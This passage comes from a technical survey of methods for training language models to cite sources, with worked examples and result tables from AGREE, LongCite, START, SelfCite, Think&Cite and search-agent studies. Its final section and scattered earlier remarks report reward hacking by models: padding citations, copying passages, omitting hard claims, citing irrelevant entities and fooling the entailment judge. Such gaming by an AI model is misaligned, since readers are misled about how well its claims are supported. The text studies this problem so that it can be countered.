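The student cited almost as well as its teacher, ChatGPT, on all three datasets. But ChatGPT itself cited poorly on ELI5, where about half of each model's sentences lacked adequate citations. Much of the student's gain over the prompted LLaMA model probably came from learning to cite at all, since the prompted model gave citations for very few of its sentences.

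Distillation also made the answers shorter. On ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, the student averaged 3.4 sentences per answer, compared with 4.6 for the prompted LLaMA model and 3.8 for ChatGPT. The share of supported sentences rose from 19.6% to 51.3%. The researchers then started reinforcement learning from the distilled model.

### Labelling a model's own answers

Distillation needs a stronger model, and the owner of that model may restrict what others do with its outputs. AGREE, a method that Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, trains a model on its own answers instead. The researchers took 4,500 queries from three existing datasets and ignored the reference answers. They built the training data in four steps:

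1. *Answer.* The base model reads five retrieved passages and writes several answers to the query.
2. *Cite.* An entailment model compares each sentence with each passage. Software cites the passage with the highest score if that score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the sentence gets no citation and goes on a list of unsupported statements.
3. *Filter.* Software keeps the answer with the largest share of supported sentences.
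4. *Train.* The base model learns to write that answer with its citations, and to state which sentences are unsupported.

Suppose the query is who was in charge of building the Brooklyn Bridge, the passages are P1 to P4 from the earlier prompt, and the model writes two answers:

| Answer | Sentence | What the entailment model finds | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge but died in 1869. | P2 is enough | P2 |
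| A | His son Washington replaced him as chief engineer and fell ill in 1872. | P2 and P3 each support half | none |
| A | Emily Roebling was the first person to cross the finished bridge. | No passage mentions this | none |
| B | John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, died in 1869. | P2 is enough | P2 |
| B | His son Washington took over as chief engineer. | P2 is enough | P2 |
| B | Washington Roebling fell ill in 1872. | P3 is enough | P3 |

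AGREE accepts answer B and rejects answer A because all three sentences in B have support and only one in A does. The second sentence of A is a sound claim, but AGREE attaches at most one passage to each sentence, so it can't label a claim that needs two passages. If every answer had been as poor as A, AGREE would still have kept one, and the model would have learned to point out the two unsupported sentences.

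AGREE's training improved citations on ASQA, which was not among the three training datasets. For LLaMA-2-13B, citation recall rose from 38.2% with an ordinary citing prompt to 50.2%, and precision from 39.4% to 55.3%. Answer coverage hardly changed (35.2% to 35.7%). For text-bison, a commercial Google model, recall rose from 47.3% to 65.9% and coverage stayed at 39.5%. On QAMPARI, LLaMA's recall rose from 10.2% to 40.4%, but its answer coverage fell from 21.0% to 17.1%. The trained models also processed about 1,210 tokens per query instead of 2,800, because their prompts no longer needed demonstrations.

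A stronger teacher still produced better data. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaMA on text-bison's labelled answers instead of its own, recall on ASQA reached 58.5%. More varied queries also helped. Text-bison's recall on QAMPARI was 43.7% when it trained on queries from Natural Questions alone and 60.1% when it trained on queries from all three datasets.

### Starting from a document

Existing datasets have few questions about very long documents. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, started from the documents and had a model invent the questions. They took 50,000 texts of up to 128,000 tokens from the training data of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and used GLM-4 for all the writing:

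1. GLM-4 reads a document and proposes five questions, and software picks one. The prompt varies at random, asking for questions about specific facts, questions that need a summary, questions that need several steps of reasoning, or questions of any kind.
2. GLM-4 answers the question from the full document, without citations.
3. Software cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to search for related chunks, about 40 in total. GLM-4 adds chunk labels to the answer without changing its wording.
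4. A chunk can start or stop in the middle of a sentence, so software joins each cited chunk to its neighbours and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 picks the sentences that support the claim, or reports that there are none.
5. Software discards the answer if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation.

This left 44,600 examples. The final filter is far more lenient than AGREE's choice of the best answer because it counts citations without testing them. Answer A about the bridge would pass with only one of its three sentences cited. Still, without the filter, one trained model's citation precision fell from 78.1% to 71.2% on 50 real user queries, while recall stayed about the same.

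Adding citations after the answer is written keeps the answer more correct. When GLM-4 wrote and cited in one pass, its answers were only 95% as correct as its answers without citations. When it saw only sentences retrieved for the question, that figure fell to 79%. Its citations were then better than those from the five-step pipeline, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) of 79.1 instead of 65.8, but Zhang and colleagues chose the pipeline because its answers were more correct.

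They mixed the examples with 76,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned two open models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write and cite in one pass. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results on 1,000 questions about long documents:

| Model | Citation F1 | Average length of a citation (tokens) | Correctness with citations | Correctness without citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
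| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted | 67.2 | 132 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on LongCite's data | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 | 67.6 |

The trained Llama model cited better than the pipeline that had produced its training data. When the researchers trained this model on the same questions and answers with the citations removed (last column), its answers were less correct, so learning to cite seems to have improved the answers. GLM-4-9B showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the answers became longer.

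One question in the test was whether Duke Energy and Affiliated Managers Group are both based in Massachusetts. The GLM-4-9B model trained without citations attributed Affiliated Managers Group's list of offices to Duke Energy and answered that both had an office there. The version trained with citations cited a separate sentence for each company and answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the models trained without citations drew mostly on the beginning of a long report. They suggest that sentence numbers in the answer help a model keep track of which parts of the document it has already used.

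The form of the citations also affected the results. In one experiment, the pipeline retrieved single sentences from anywhere in the document instead of choosing them from larger chunks. GLM-4-9B trained on this data had a citation F1 of 50.1 on the 50 user queries, compared with 63.6 when trained on the usual data. The researchers attribute the difference to long strings of scattered sentence numbers, which are hard for a model to learn.

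### Learning from filtered attempts

A model can also generate its own documents. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes START, a method that needs only questions, an entailment model and the model being trained, LLaMA-2-13B. The model answers each question from memory in up to five sentences and splits the answer into single claims. Software sorts the claims into random groups, and the model writes a 100-word document around each group. Software then adds documents written for other questions as distractors. Each claim is cited to the document that was written from it. According to an entailment model, the cited documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements in the resulting 5,000 examples. The documents may contain false statements, but an example can still show correctly which text supports which claim.

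The model first trains briefly on a fifth of these examples. It then answers the synthetic questions again, several times each, and software filters the attempts. To pass, an answer must have full support for every sentence and contain at least 80% of the claims in the original answer. Answer A about the bridge would fail because of its last sentence. Software ranks the answers by this reward:

reward = *C* / *R* if every sentence has full support, and 0 otherwise

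Here *C* is the share of the original claims that the answer contains. *R* is the probability of the answer given only the relevant documents, divided by its probability given all the documents. If the distractors make the answer less likely, *R* is greater than 1 and the reward falls.

The model trains on the best answer to each question. It also learns from weaker attempts through preference training, which pairs the best answer with one that has good support but omits too much, and with one that is fuller but poorly supported. The whole cycle runs three times. In the table, each cell gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage, in per cent:

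| Version of LLaMA-2-13B | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 38.4 / 39.4 / 35.2 | 17.3 / 15.8 / 13.4 |
| Synthetic examples only | 23.2 / 23.9 / 39.2 | 9.9 / 10.2 / 11.9 |
| START, three cycles | 76.2 / 84.2 / 44.2 | 62.4 / 69.1 / 9.6 |
| START without the synthetic examples | 67.3 / 58.2 / 28.6 | 46.8 / 38.4 / 6.4 |
| START without preference training | 55.7 / 58.3 / 40.7 | 25.3 / 26.2 / 11.9 |

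Training on the synthetic examples alone produced worse citations than prompting did. The examples were useful mainly because they helped the model produce attempts that passed the filter. In the first cycle, 42.5% of attempts passed, compared with 3.2% when the model had not seen the synthetic examples. By the third cycle, 95.9% passed. Training on the synthetic examples for ten passes gave worse citations than a single cycle of self-improvement.

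Answer coverage rose on ASQA but fell by more than a quarter on ELI5, where readers would get less complete answers. As with ReClaim, part of that fall may come from the model no longer filling gaps from memory. Huang, Hu and colleagues found that the five retrieved passages contained only 9.1% of the claims expected on ELI5, so a model that used only those passages could hardly do better than START's 9.6%.

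### Errors from the teacher and the filter

AGREE and START use the same entailment model to select training data and to score the results. A trained model could learn to write sentences that the entailment model wrongly accepts, which would raise its citation scores without benefiting readers. START tested for this by having two people check 30 answers from each of five systems. They found full support for 76.2% of START's statements, compared with 68.5% for ChatGPT and 54.6% for a LLaMA-2-13B distilled from Llama-3-70B. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the sample is small.

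Filtering can also discourage useful sentences. Ye and colleagues warn that their entailment model is poor at recognising partial support, so the trained model may favour claims that one passage supports completely. In the bridge example, the accepted answer repeats the passages almost word for word, while the rejected one includes a sentence that combines two of them. Near-copies are easy to verify but less useful to a reader who wants several sources combined.

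A language model used as the judge can have the same bias. Under the prompt for LongCite's GPT-4o judge, a statement counts as fully supported only if it is "almost identical" to part of the source. GPT-4o only scored the finished models, but a pipeline that used this prompt as a filter would throw out most paraphrases. On the 50 user queries, the trained Llama model got a citation F1 of 82.6 from human raters and 67.4 from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to pronouns in the cited text that GPT-4o couldn't resolve, though the prompt's strict wording may also have contributed.

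A citation filter can't fix every error that a student learns from its teacher. It can remove a sentence that cites the wrong passage, but it can't catch a false claim that the cited passage also makes, or add a fact that the teacher missed. A larger teacher isn't always better, either. Huang, Feng and colleagues distilled LLaMA-2-13B from two open models using the same questions and documents. On ASQA, the student of Mixtral-8x7B reached a citation recall of 64.9%, compared with 60.4% for the student of the larger Llama-3-70B. LongCite's students did better than the pipeline that generated their training data, perhaps because a student can average out its teacher's occasional mistakes. It is more likely to copy mistakes that recur throughout the data.

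### Giving the marker a meaning

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that better data is not enough because of how a model represents citation markers. Every token enters a language model as an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. The marker for passage 1 normally has the same embedding whether the passage is about the Brooklyn Bridge or Titan, so the model has to infer what the marker refers to from the rest of the prompt.

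C²-Cite gives each marker an embedding made from its passage. If passage *i* has *N* tokens with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, its marker gets their average:

*c*ᵢ = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *N*

It also changes how the model writes a citation. At each step, a small classifier called a router decides whether the next token should be a word or a marker. For a marker, the model turns its current internal state into a vector *z* and compares it with every passage. The probability of citing passage *i* is

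p(*i*) = exp(*c*ᵢ · *z*) / (sum of exp(*c*ⱼ · *z*) over all passages *j*)

The model therefore chooses a passage by similarity in content instead of by predicting the right digit. During training, a further term makes the model attend to earlier markers as it writes the next words, and more to near markers than to distant ones. Like constrained decoding, this method needs more control over the model than many commercial services allow.

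Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SynSciQA++, an existing synthetic dataset, with and without these changes. Each cell again gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.9 / 60.0 / 38.6 | 35.5 / 33.2 / 9.2 | 16.9 / 12.4 / 18.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.9 / 47.4 / 41.2 | 25.4 / 26.3 / 9.0 | 25.0 / 26.2 / 16.0 |
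| C²-Cite | 74.4 / 76.3 / 48.8 | 53.9 / 55.8 / 10.7 | 26.9 / 32.8 / 13.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced worse citations than prompting on two of the three datasets, while C²-Cite, trained on the same data, produced better ones on all three. Most of the benefit came from the new embeddings. With ordinary embeddings for the markers and everything else unchanged, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8, close to the 47.1 of ordinary fine-tuning. C²-Cite's average F1 across the three datasets was also slightly higher than FRONT's (53.2 against 50.3).

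Yu and colleagues also found that answers were less correct after ordinary fine-tuning on data with citations than on the same data with the citations removed. LongCite's experiments showed the opposite. The two studies used different data, tasks and measures of correctness, so neither result is likely to hold for citation training in general. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and the other models trained with these recipes are no newer, so there is little public evidence on how much such data would help a 2026 frontier model.

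### Which sentences need a citation

Training data also teaches a model when to leave a citation out. In AGREE's data, a sentence has no citation if the software found no support for it. LongCite prompts GLM-4 not to cite introductions, summaries or inferences. Neither rule is based on asking readers which sentences they want to check.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people to choose which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. They started with 6,000 sentences that editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording, jargon, a disputed fact or a medical claim without a source. They sorted these into eight categories and paired sentences from different categories. One participant judged each pair. After they removed pairs with broken sentences, 2,596 remained, and 11 language models also chose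 between the sentences in these pairs.

People chose medical sentences over those in every other category, and over vague ones 75.9% of the time. The best model, from DeepSeek, agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model may have done better than this figure suggests, because only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, and the choices between many categories were nearly even.

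The clearest differences appeared for particular kinds of sentence. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose each kind, in per cent:

| Who chose | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Contains a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7 | 61.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 70B | 74.8 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Small | 64.5 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 51.2 |

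Llama 70B chose the "citation needed" sentences 27.4% more often than people did, a difference of 16 percentage points. Ando and Harada suspect that models learned this from Wikipedia, where the tag is very common. They didn't test this, and the group includes medical claims without a source, so how the models handle medical text may explain some of the difference. All 11 models chose sentences with numbers or names less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude came close on numbers. Errors in dates and amounts are easy to find by checking a source, so those missing citations would be among the most useful.

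The researchers then trained five models on 1,206 of the human choices, using preference training. Overall agreement with people on other pairs rose, in relative terms, by 11.8% for Llama 1B (from chance to about 56%), 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large. Mistral Small barely changed, and Llama 70B, which had overselected the tagged sentences the most, got 1.6% worse. Ando and Harada conclude that training can reduce the influence of Wikipedia's tags, but they don't report how often the trained models chose the tagged sentences.

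## Automated rewards for well-supported citations

AGREE and START use an entailment model to choose which answers a language model should imitate. The entailment model's output can also serve as a reward. Software scores each answer the language model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automated reward needs no human comparisons, whereas WebGPT and GopherCite needed tens of thousands to get theirs. But the language model learns whatever raises the score, including tricks that don't help readers.

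### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which citation was bad. Huang and colleagues, who had already taught LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, went on to train it with three rewards, each given at a different place in the text:

| Reward | Earns +0.2 | Earns −0.2 | Where the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Each expected fact in the answer | Each expected fact that is missing | The token that ends the answer |
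| Citation recall | Each sentence that its cited passages fully support | Every other sentence | The last token of the sentence |
| Citation precision | Each relevant citation | Every other citation | The closing bracket of the citation |

The expected facts come from the datasets, and an entailment model makes both citation judgements by ALCE's rules. Take the four-sentence answer that illustrated those rules earlier, and suppose that it contains three of four expected facts:

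| Part of the answer | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A: one good citation and one irrelevant one | | +0.2 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| Sentence B: two citations, both needed | | +0.2 | +0.2, +0.2 |
| Sentence C: one citation that doesn't support it | | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sentence D: no citation | | −0.2 | |
| End of the answer | +0.4 | | |

These rewards add up to +0.6. An overall reward would assign the whole +0.6 to the last token, and it would take training on many other answers to identify sentence C as the worst part of this one. With separate rewards, the model receives the penalty for C at the end of C.

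Huang and colleagues used the rewards for reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in GopherCite. They also used them for *rejection sampling*, where the model writes many answers and then trains on the best. In the ordinary version, the model writes 16 complete answers and software keeps the one with the highest overall reward. In the fine-grained version, software keeps eight partial answers, has the model write two possible next sentences for each, and keeps the best eight of the resulting 16.

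Each cell gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage, in per cent:

| Training after imitation of ChatGPT | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 / 68.0 / 35.6 | 49.7 / 45.7 / 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall reward | 75.8 / 70.1 / 34.3 | 51.8 / 49.3 / 11.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 76.3 / 72.4 / 36.0 | 51.3 / 51.1 / 11.6 |
| Rejection sampling, overall reward | 74.9 / 68.5 / 38.0 | 54.1 / 49.0 / 11.6 |
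| Rejection sampling, separate rewards | 76.7 / 74.4 / 40.1 | 58.8 / 55.0 / 11.7 |
| Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 77.8 / 76.3 / 40.1 | 60.9 / 60.2 / 11.5 |

Separate rewards gave better results in nearly every comparison, and rejection sampling helped more than reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the fine-grained version also discards weak answers after every sentence, so its larger advantage may come partly from this filtering. The reinforcement-learning rows are therefore the fairer test of where to place the reward, and the differences there are small.

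The gains varied across datasets. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the full training raised citation recall only from 18.7% to 19.5%. On ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, the share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of factually accurate claims rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%. The small change in accuracy is unsurprising because none of the citation rewards depends on whether a passage is true.

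The researchers also read 30 answers from the best version of the model. In most of the citation errors they found (63%), the model misrepresented the cited passage. Another 32% were unnecessary citations, and 5% were correct facts with the wrong passage number.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Once rejection sampling drops a partial answer, it can't return to it. A tree search can. Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, applied one to cited answers. Their method involves no training of the model and uses the reward only while the model is answering. Each node of the tree is a sentence with its citations, so a path from the root to a leaf is a complete answer. The system repeats four steps, up to 30 times:

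1. *Select.* Software picks the most promising node in the tree.
2. *Expand.* The model writes a search query for the next sentence and reads the top three passages. If they don't help, it criticises its query and writes a better one, up to ten times. It then writes the sentence and cites the passages.
3. *Evaluate.* Software scores all the sentences on the path so far.
4. *Update.* Software averages this score into the value of every earlier node on the path.

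In one example, the model was asked about a natural place called Gunnison. It searched for "Gunnison natural place location nearby" and found nothing useful, so it changed the query to "Gunnison natural place attractions" and wrote a sentence that cited two of the new passages.

The selection step has to balance branches that have scored well against branches that the software has hardly explored. If V(*s*) is the average score of node *s* and N(*s*) is the number of visits to it, the software picks the node with the highest

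V(*s*) + 0.2 · √(ln N(parent of *s*) / N(*s*))

Suppose a parent has had ten visits. A child with an average of 0.80 after six visits gets a score of 0.92, and a child with an average of 0.70 after one visit gets a score of 1.00. The software tries the second child even though its average is lower.

The score in the evaluation step has two parts. The first measures text quality and is higher when an existing model trained on human preferences gives the sentences a higher probability than a reference model does. The second is the citation F1 of the answer so far, which in the four-sentence example above would be 0.67 after sentence A, 0.86 after B, 0.63 after C and 0.55 after D. The drop at C lowers the value of that branch, so the software is more likely to return to B and try a different third sentence.

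These are the results with GPT-4o, again as citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage:

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 68.5 / 75.6 / 41.3 | 25.9 / 27.0 / 22.2 | 53.1 / 55.2 / 20.3 |
| Best of four answers by citation recall | 83.4 / 82.3 / 42.1 | 33.1 / 32.8 / 32.6 | 68.2 / 65.7 / 19.4 |
| Tree search | 89.5 / 87.1 / 50.1 | 50.6 / 52.8 / 45.2 | 85.6 / 80.2 / 25.9 |

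On ASQA, drawing four answers and keeping the best produced more than two-thirds of the gain in citation recall. Tree search added much more on the other two datasets, and it was the only method that clearly raised answer coverage on all three. New searches for each sentence probably contributed to this, although searching alone was not enough. When GPT-4o searched as it wrote, without a tree, its coverage on ASQA was only 40.3%.

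Li and Ng also tested the system on ASQA with parts removed one at a time. Without the citation reward, recall fell from 89.5% to 81.3% and coverage from 50.1% to 46.7%. Without the tree, recall fell to 78.2% and coverage to 42.1%. The resources the search required limited the number of experiments they could run.

### A reward from the model's own probabilities

All of these rewards need an outside judge. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) instead measures how the cited text affects the probability that the model assigns to its own claim. If the citation is good, removing the cited text should lower that probability, and keeping only that text should leave it high.

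Let *r* be the claim, *C* all the source text in the prompt, *E* the cited sentences, and *C* \ *E* the source text without them. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the prompt throughout. The two measures are

drop = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)

The reward is their sum. Because log p(*r* | *C*) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, it cancels:

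reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

The software therefore needs only two probabilities for each citation. Take the claim that Washington Roebling fell ill about two years after work on the Brooklyn Bridge began. It needs P1 for the start of work and P3 for the illness. SelfCite cites sentences, but the four passages from the earlier prompt can stand in for them. Suppose the model gives the claim a probability of 0.20 when it sees all four. The other probabilities here are also invented, and the logarithms are natural:

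| Cited | Probability from the cited passages alone | Probability without them | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P3 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 3.00 | −0.22 | 2.77 |
| P3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.30 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| P4 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −3.69 | −3.69 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.005 | 3.69 | 0.00 | 3.69 |

For P1 and P3, the drop is log(0.20/0.01) = 3.00 and the hold is log(0.16/0.20) = −0.22. The sum is log(0.16/0.01) = 2.77. This correct citation scores higher than the incomplete and wrong ones, but citing everything scores higher still because the formula doesn't penalize length. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded any citation of more than 384 tokens unless it was a single sentence.

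They started from the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on LongCite's data and used the reward in two ways. For best-of-n, the model wrote its answer, then drew ten candidate citations for each statement, and software kept the one with the highest reward. On average, only 4.8 of the ten were distinct. For preference training, they took 2,000 questions about long documents and trained the model to prefer its answers with the improved citations over the same answers with the original ones.

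| Version | Citation F1 | Average length of a citation (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite's Llama-3.1-8B, rerun | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best-of-n | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, then best-of-n | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Preference training produced about the same gain as best-of-n without the extra sampling for every answer. Answers stayed about as correct as before (69.6 and 69.8 out of 100). On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, best-of-n raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6 with the drop alone, 67.0 with the hold alone and 68.8 with both.

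Rewards for candidate citations can differ only slightly. One statement in a summary of a government report needed to cite sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation left out 302 and included 305, and it received a reward of 0.547. The correct citation received 0.578.

LongCite's data came from a much larger model, so Chuang and colleagues also tried starting without that data. They labelled 11,000 examples by removing parts of the source text and measuring the effect on the answer. A model trained on these examples had a citation F1 of 65.7. Preference training and best-of-n sampling together raised this to 71.5, still below the 73.8 that the LongCite model scored before any reward was used.

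Because the reward measures what the model relied on, a good citation earns little if the claim stays likely after the cited text is removed. This happens when the model learned the fact in training or when another sentence in the document makes the same point. The same kind of removal can also test whether a finished citation is faithful.

### Rewards for search agents

More recent work applies automated rewards to agents that have to find their own sources. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recover missing citations. The model sees a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed. It can take up to five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar index or reading a paper, and has to select one paper that its searches returned, so it can't invent a reference. The reward is the simplest kind, 1 if the model selects the paper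 originally cited and 0 otherwise.

The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and training compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This method, called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), is also used to train the other two agents in this section.

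Training on only 350 passages raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from 2025 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7%, and Google's larger open model Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. One passage described how a decision to refuse a harmful request is "mediated by a single direction". The untrained model ended up searching for cognitive psychology, while the trained one kept the passage's distinctive words in its search and found the paper immediately.

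Choi and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results. The bonus lowered accuracy to 52.0% with 350 training passages and made no clear difference with 1,000. They did not compare reinforcement learning with ordinary training on successful attempts, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

The author's citation is also an imperfect target. Reviewers checked 100 of the passages and judged that the cited paper directly supported the text in 68 and gave only background in 20. In 15, another paper could plausibly have fitted. An agent gets no reward for finding a better source than the author's, much as it gets no credit under gold-citation coverage.

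For questions with a short answer, *Chaining the Evidence* adds its checklist of statements to support, called a *rubric*, to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Agents trained on the ordinary reward alone began to rely on the last few clues in a question and leave the others unchecked. The two rewards combine as

reward = 0.7 · *A* + 0.3 · *A* · (*S* / *S*max)

Here *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *S* is the share of statements that the agent satisfied, and *S*max is the highest share in the group of attempts. The earlier question about the Brooklyn Bridge's chief engineer has two statements. If the best attempt satisfies both, rewards in that group would be:

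| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, both statements satisfied | 1.00 |
| Correct, one statement satisfied | 0.85 |
| Correct guess, no support | 0.70 |
| Wrong name, however good the citations | 0.00 |

The study tested a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The model answered 20.5% correctly before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training on the answer alone and 24.8% after training with the rubric. On a subset of the questions, the rubric-trained agent cited 4.3 pages per question and satisfied 5.2 of about ten statements, compared with 3.5 pages and 4.0 statements for the agent trained on the answer alone.

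Accuracy depended on the balance between the rewards. In a version with 4 billion parameters, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3% when wrong answers could also earn rubric credit. Raising the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks.

A long report has no single correct answer to check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open questions with rubrics that change during training. Before training starts, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a set of criteria. During training, it compares several reports on the same question and adds criteria for new strengths and new faults. Software drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate them best. A judge gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the score is

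score = (sum of weight × judgement over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria for faults have negative weights. Suppose there are two positive criteria, each with a weight of 1, and one fault with a weight of −1. A report that meets one positive criterion fully and the other halfway scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it also has the fault, it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25.

On a benchmark of scientific literature questions whose score includes citation quality, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79.6. The training also included a separate reward for citations, but when Shao and colleagues continued one run with and without it, the results were comparable. For reports like these, criteria about content may therefore account for most of the improvement, at least once a model has learned to cite by imitation.

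### How models can game the rewards

*Adding more citations.* SelfCite provides the clearest case. Best-of-n tends to choose slightly longer citations, and a model trained on these choices learned to cite more text. Chuang and colleagues countered this by *length balancing*. Where the rejected citation was shorter than the preferred one, they padded it with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the two. The precision and F1 scores are for HotpotQA, and the lengths are averages over all the datasets:

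| Version | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Without length balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| With length balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Even with balancing, the problem returned when they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000. The average citation grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

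A precision reward also discourages unnecessary citations. The version in Think&Cite is stricter than ALCE's because a citation counts only if the sentence would lose its support without it. The drawback is that two passages that each fully support the claim would both score zero. In *Chaining the Evidence*, software reads at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that an agent can't earn credit by citing every page it has opened. The limit was a precaution, and the paper doesn't describe an agent that tried to do this.

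An answer can also score well by leaving out whatever is hard to support. In the worked example for Huang and colleagues' rewards, deleting sentence C would raise the total by 0.4 and deleting D would raise it by 0.2. The correctness reward discourages this because omitting an expected fact lowers the total by 0.4. If C and D each contained such a fact, deleting C would leave the total unchanged and deleting D would lower it.

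To see what each kind of reward does alone, Huang and colleagues trained separate models with rejection sampling. Each cell gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage:

| Rewards | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77.7 / 75.0 / 40.2 | 20.6 / 21.7 / 17.5 | 61.3 / 56.5 / 11.9 |
| Citations only | 79.4 / 75.7 / 39.8 | 20.3 / 21.5 / 12.6 | 62.9 / 58.5 / 11.2 |
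| Correctness only | 49.5 / 67.5 / 41.3 | 16.0 / 16.7 / 23.1 | 41.1 / 43.4 / 13.6 |

When models were trained with only citation rewards, coverage fell on all three datasets, most on QAMPARI. But the answers did not become much shorter, and on ASQA they grew from 51 to 56 tokens. The models also did not seem to be listing only safe items on QAMPARI, because the share of listed items that were correct fell too, from 20.7% to 17.6%.

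On ExpertQA, the model with all three rewards and both kinds of training also wrote 14% fewer sentences than it had before, while a larger share of them had support. It may have dropped weak sentences, which might suit some readers, or avoided difficult points.

Models can game the correctness reward too. A model trained on it alone wrote longer answers to include more of the expected claims, and its citations became much worse. The list of expected claims can also be incomplete. ELI5 has only three per question, so a model gets no reward for other useful points and has no incentive to include them and risk an unsupported sentence.

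Pasting in a retrieved passage earns nearly perfect citation scores on ALCE, so a reward based only on those scores would encourage copying. Huang and colleagues noticed that their model followed the wording of the passages more closely after training. Shao and colleagues say their changing rubrics can catch and penalise faults such as copying word for word to raise citation precision, though they don't report how often this occurred. With a fixed reward, someone would have to anticipate the copying. The text-quality reward in Think&Cite may also discourage clumsy copying, but a fluent copied sentence could still score well.

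An agent rewarded by a rubric can satisfy one of its statements with a person or thing that has nothing to do with the answer. If the statement is that a bridge opened in 1883, any bridge from that year would do. *Chaining the Evidence* reports that agents learned to do this when the software no longer checked whether the statements formed a chain leading to the answer. Without this check, the 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

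Li and Ng, like Huang and colleagues, used entailment scores both as the reward and to grade the results. Their published scores, like those for AGREE and START, therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better support and how much from sentences the entailment model wrongly accepts.

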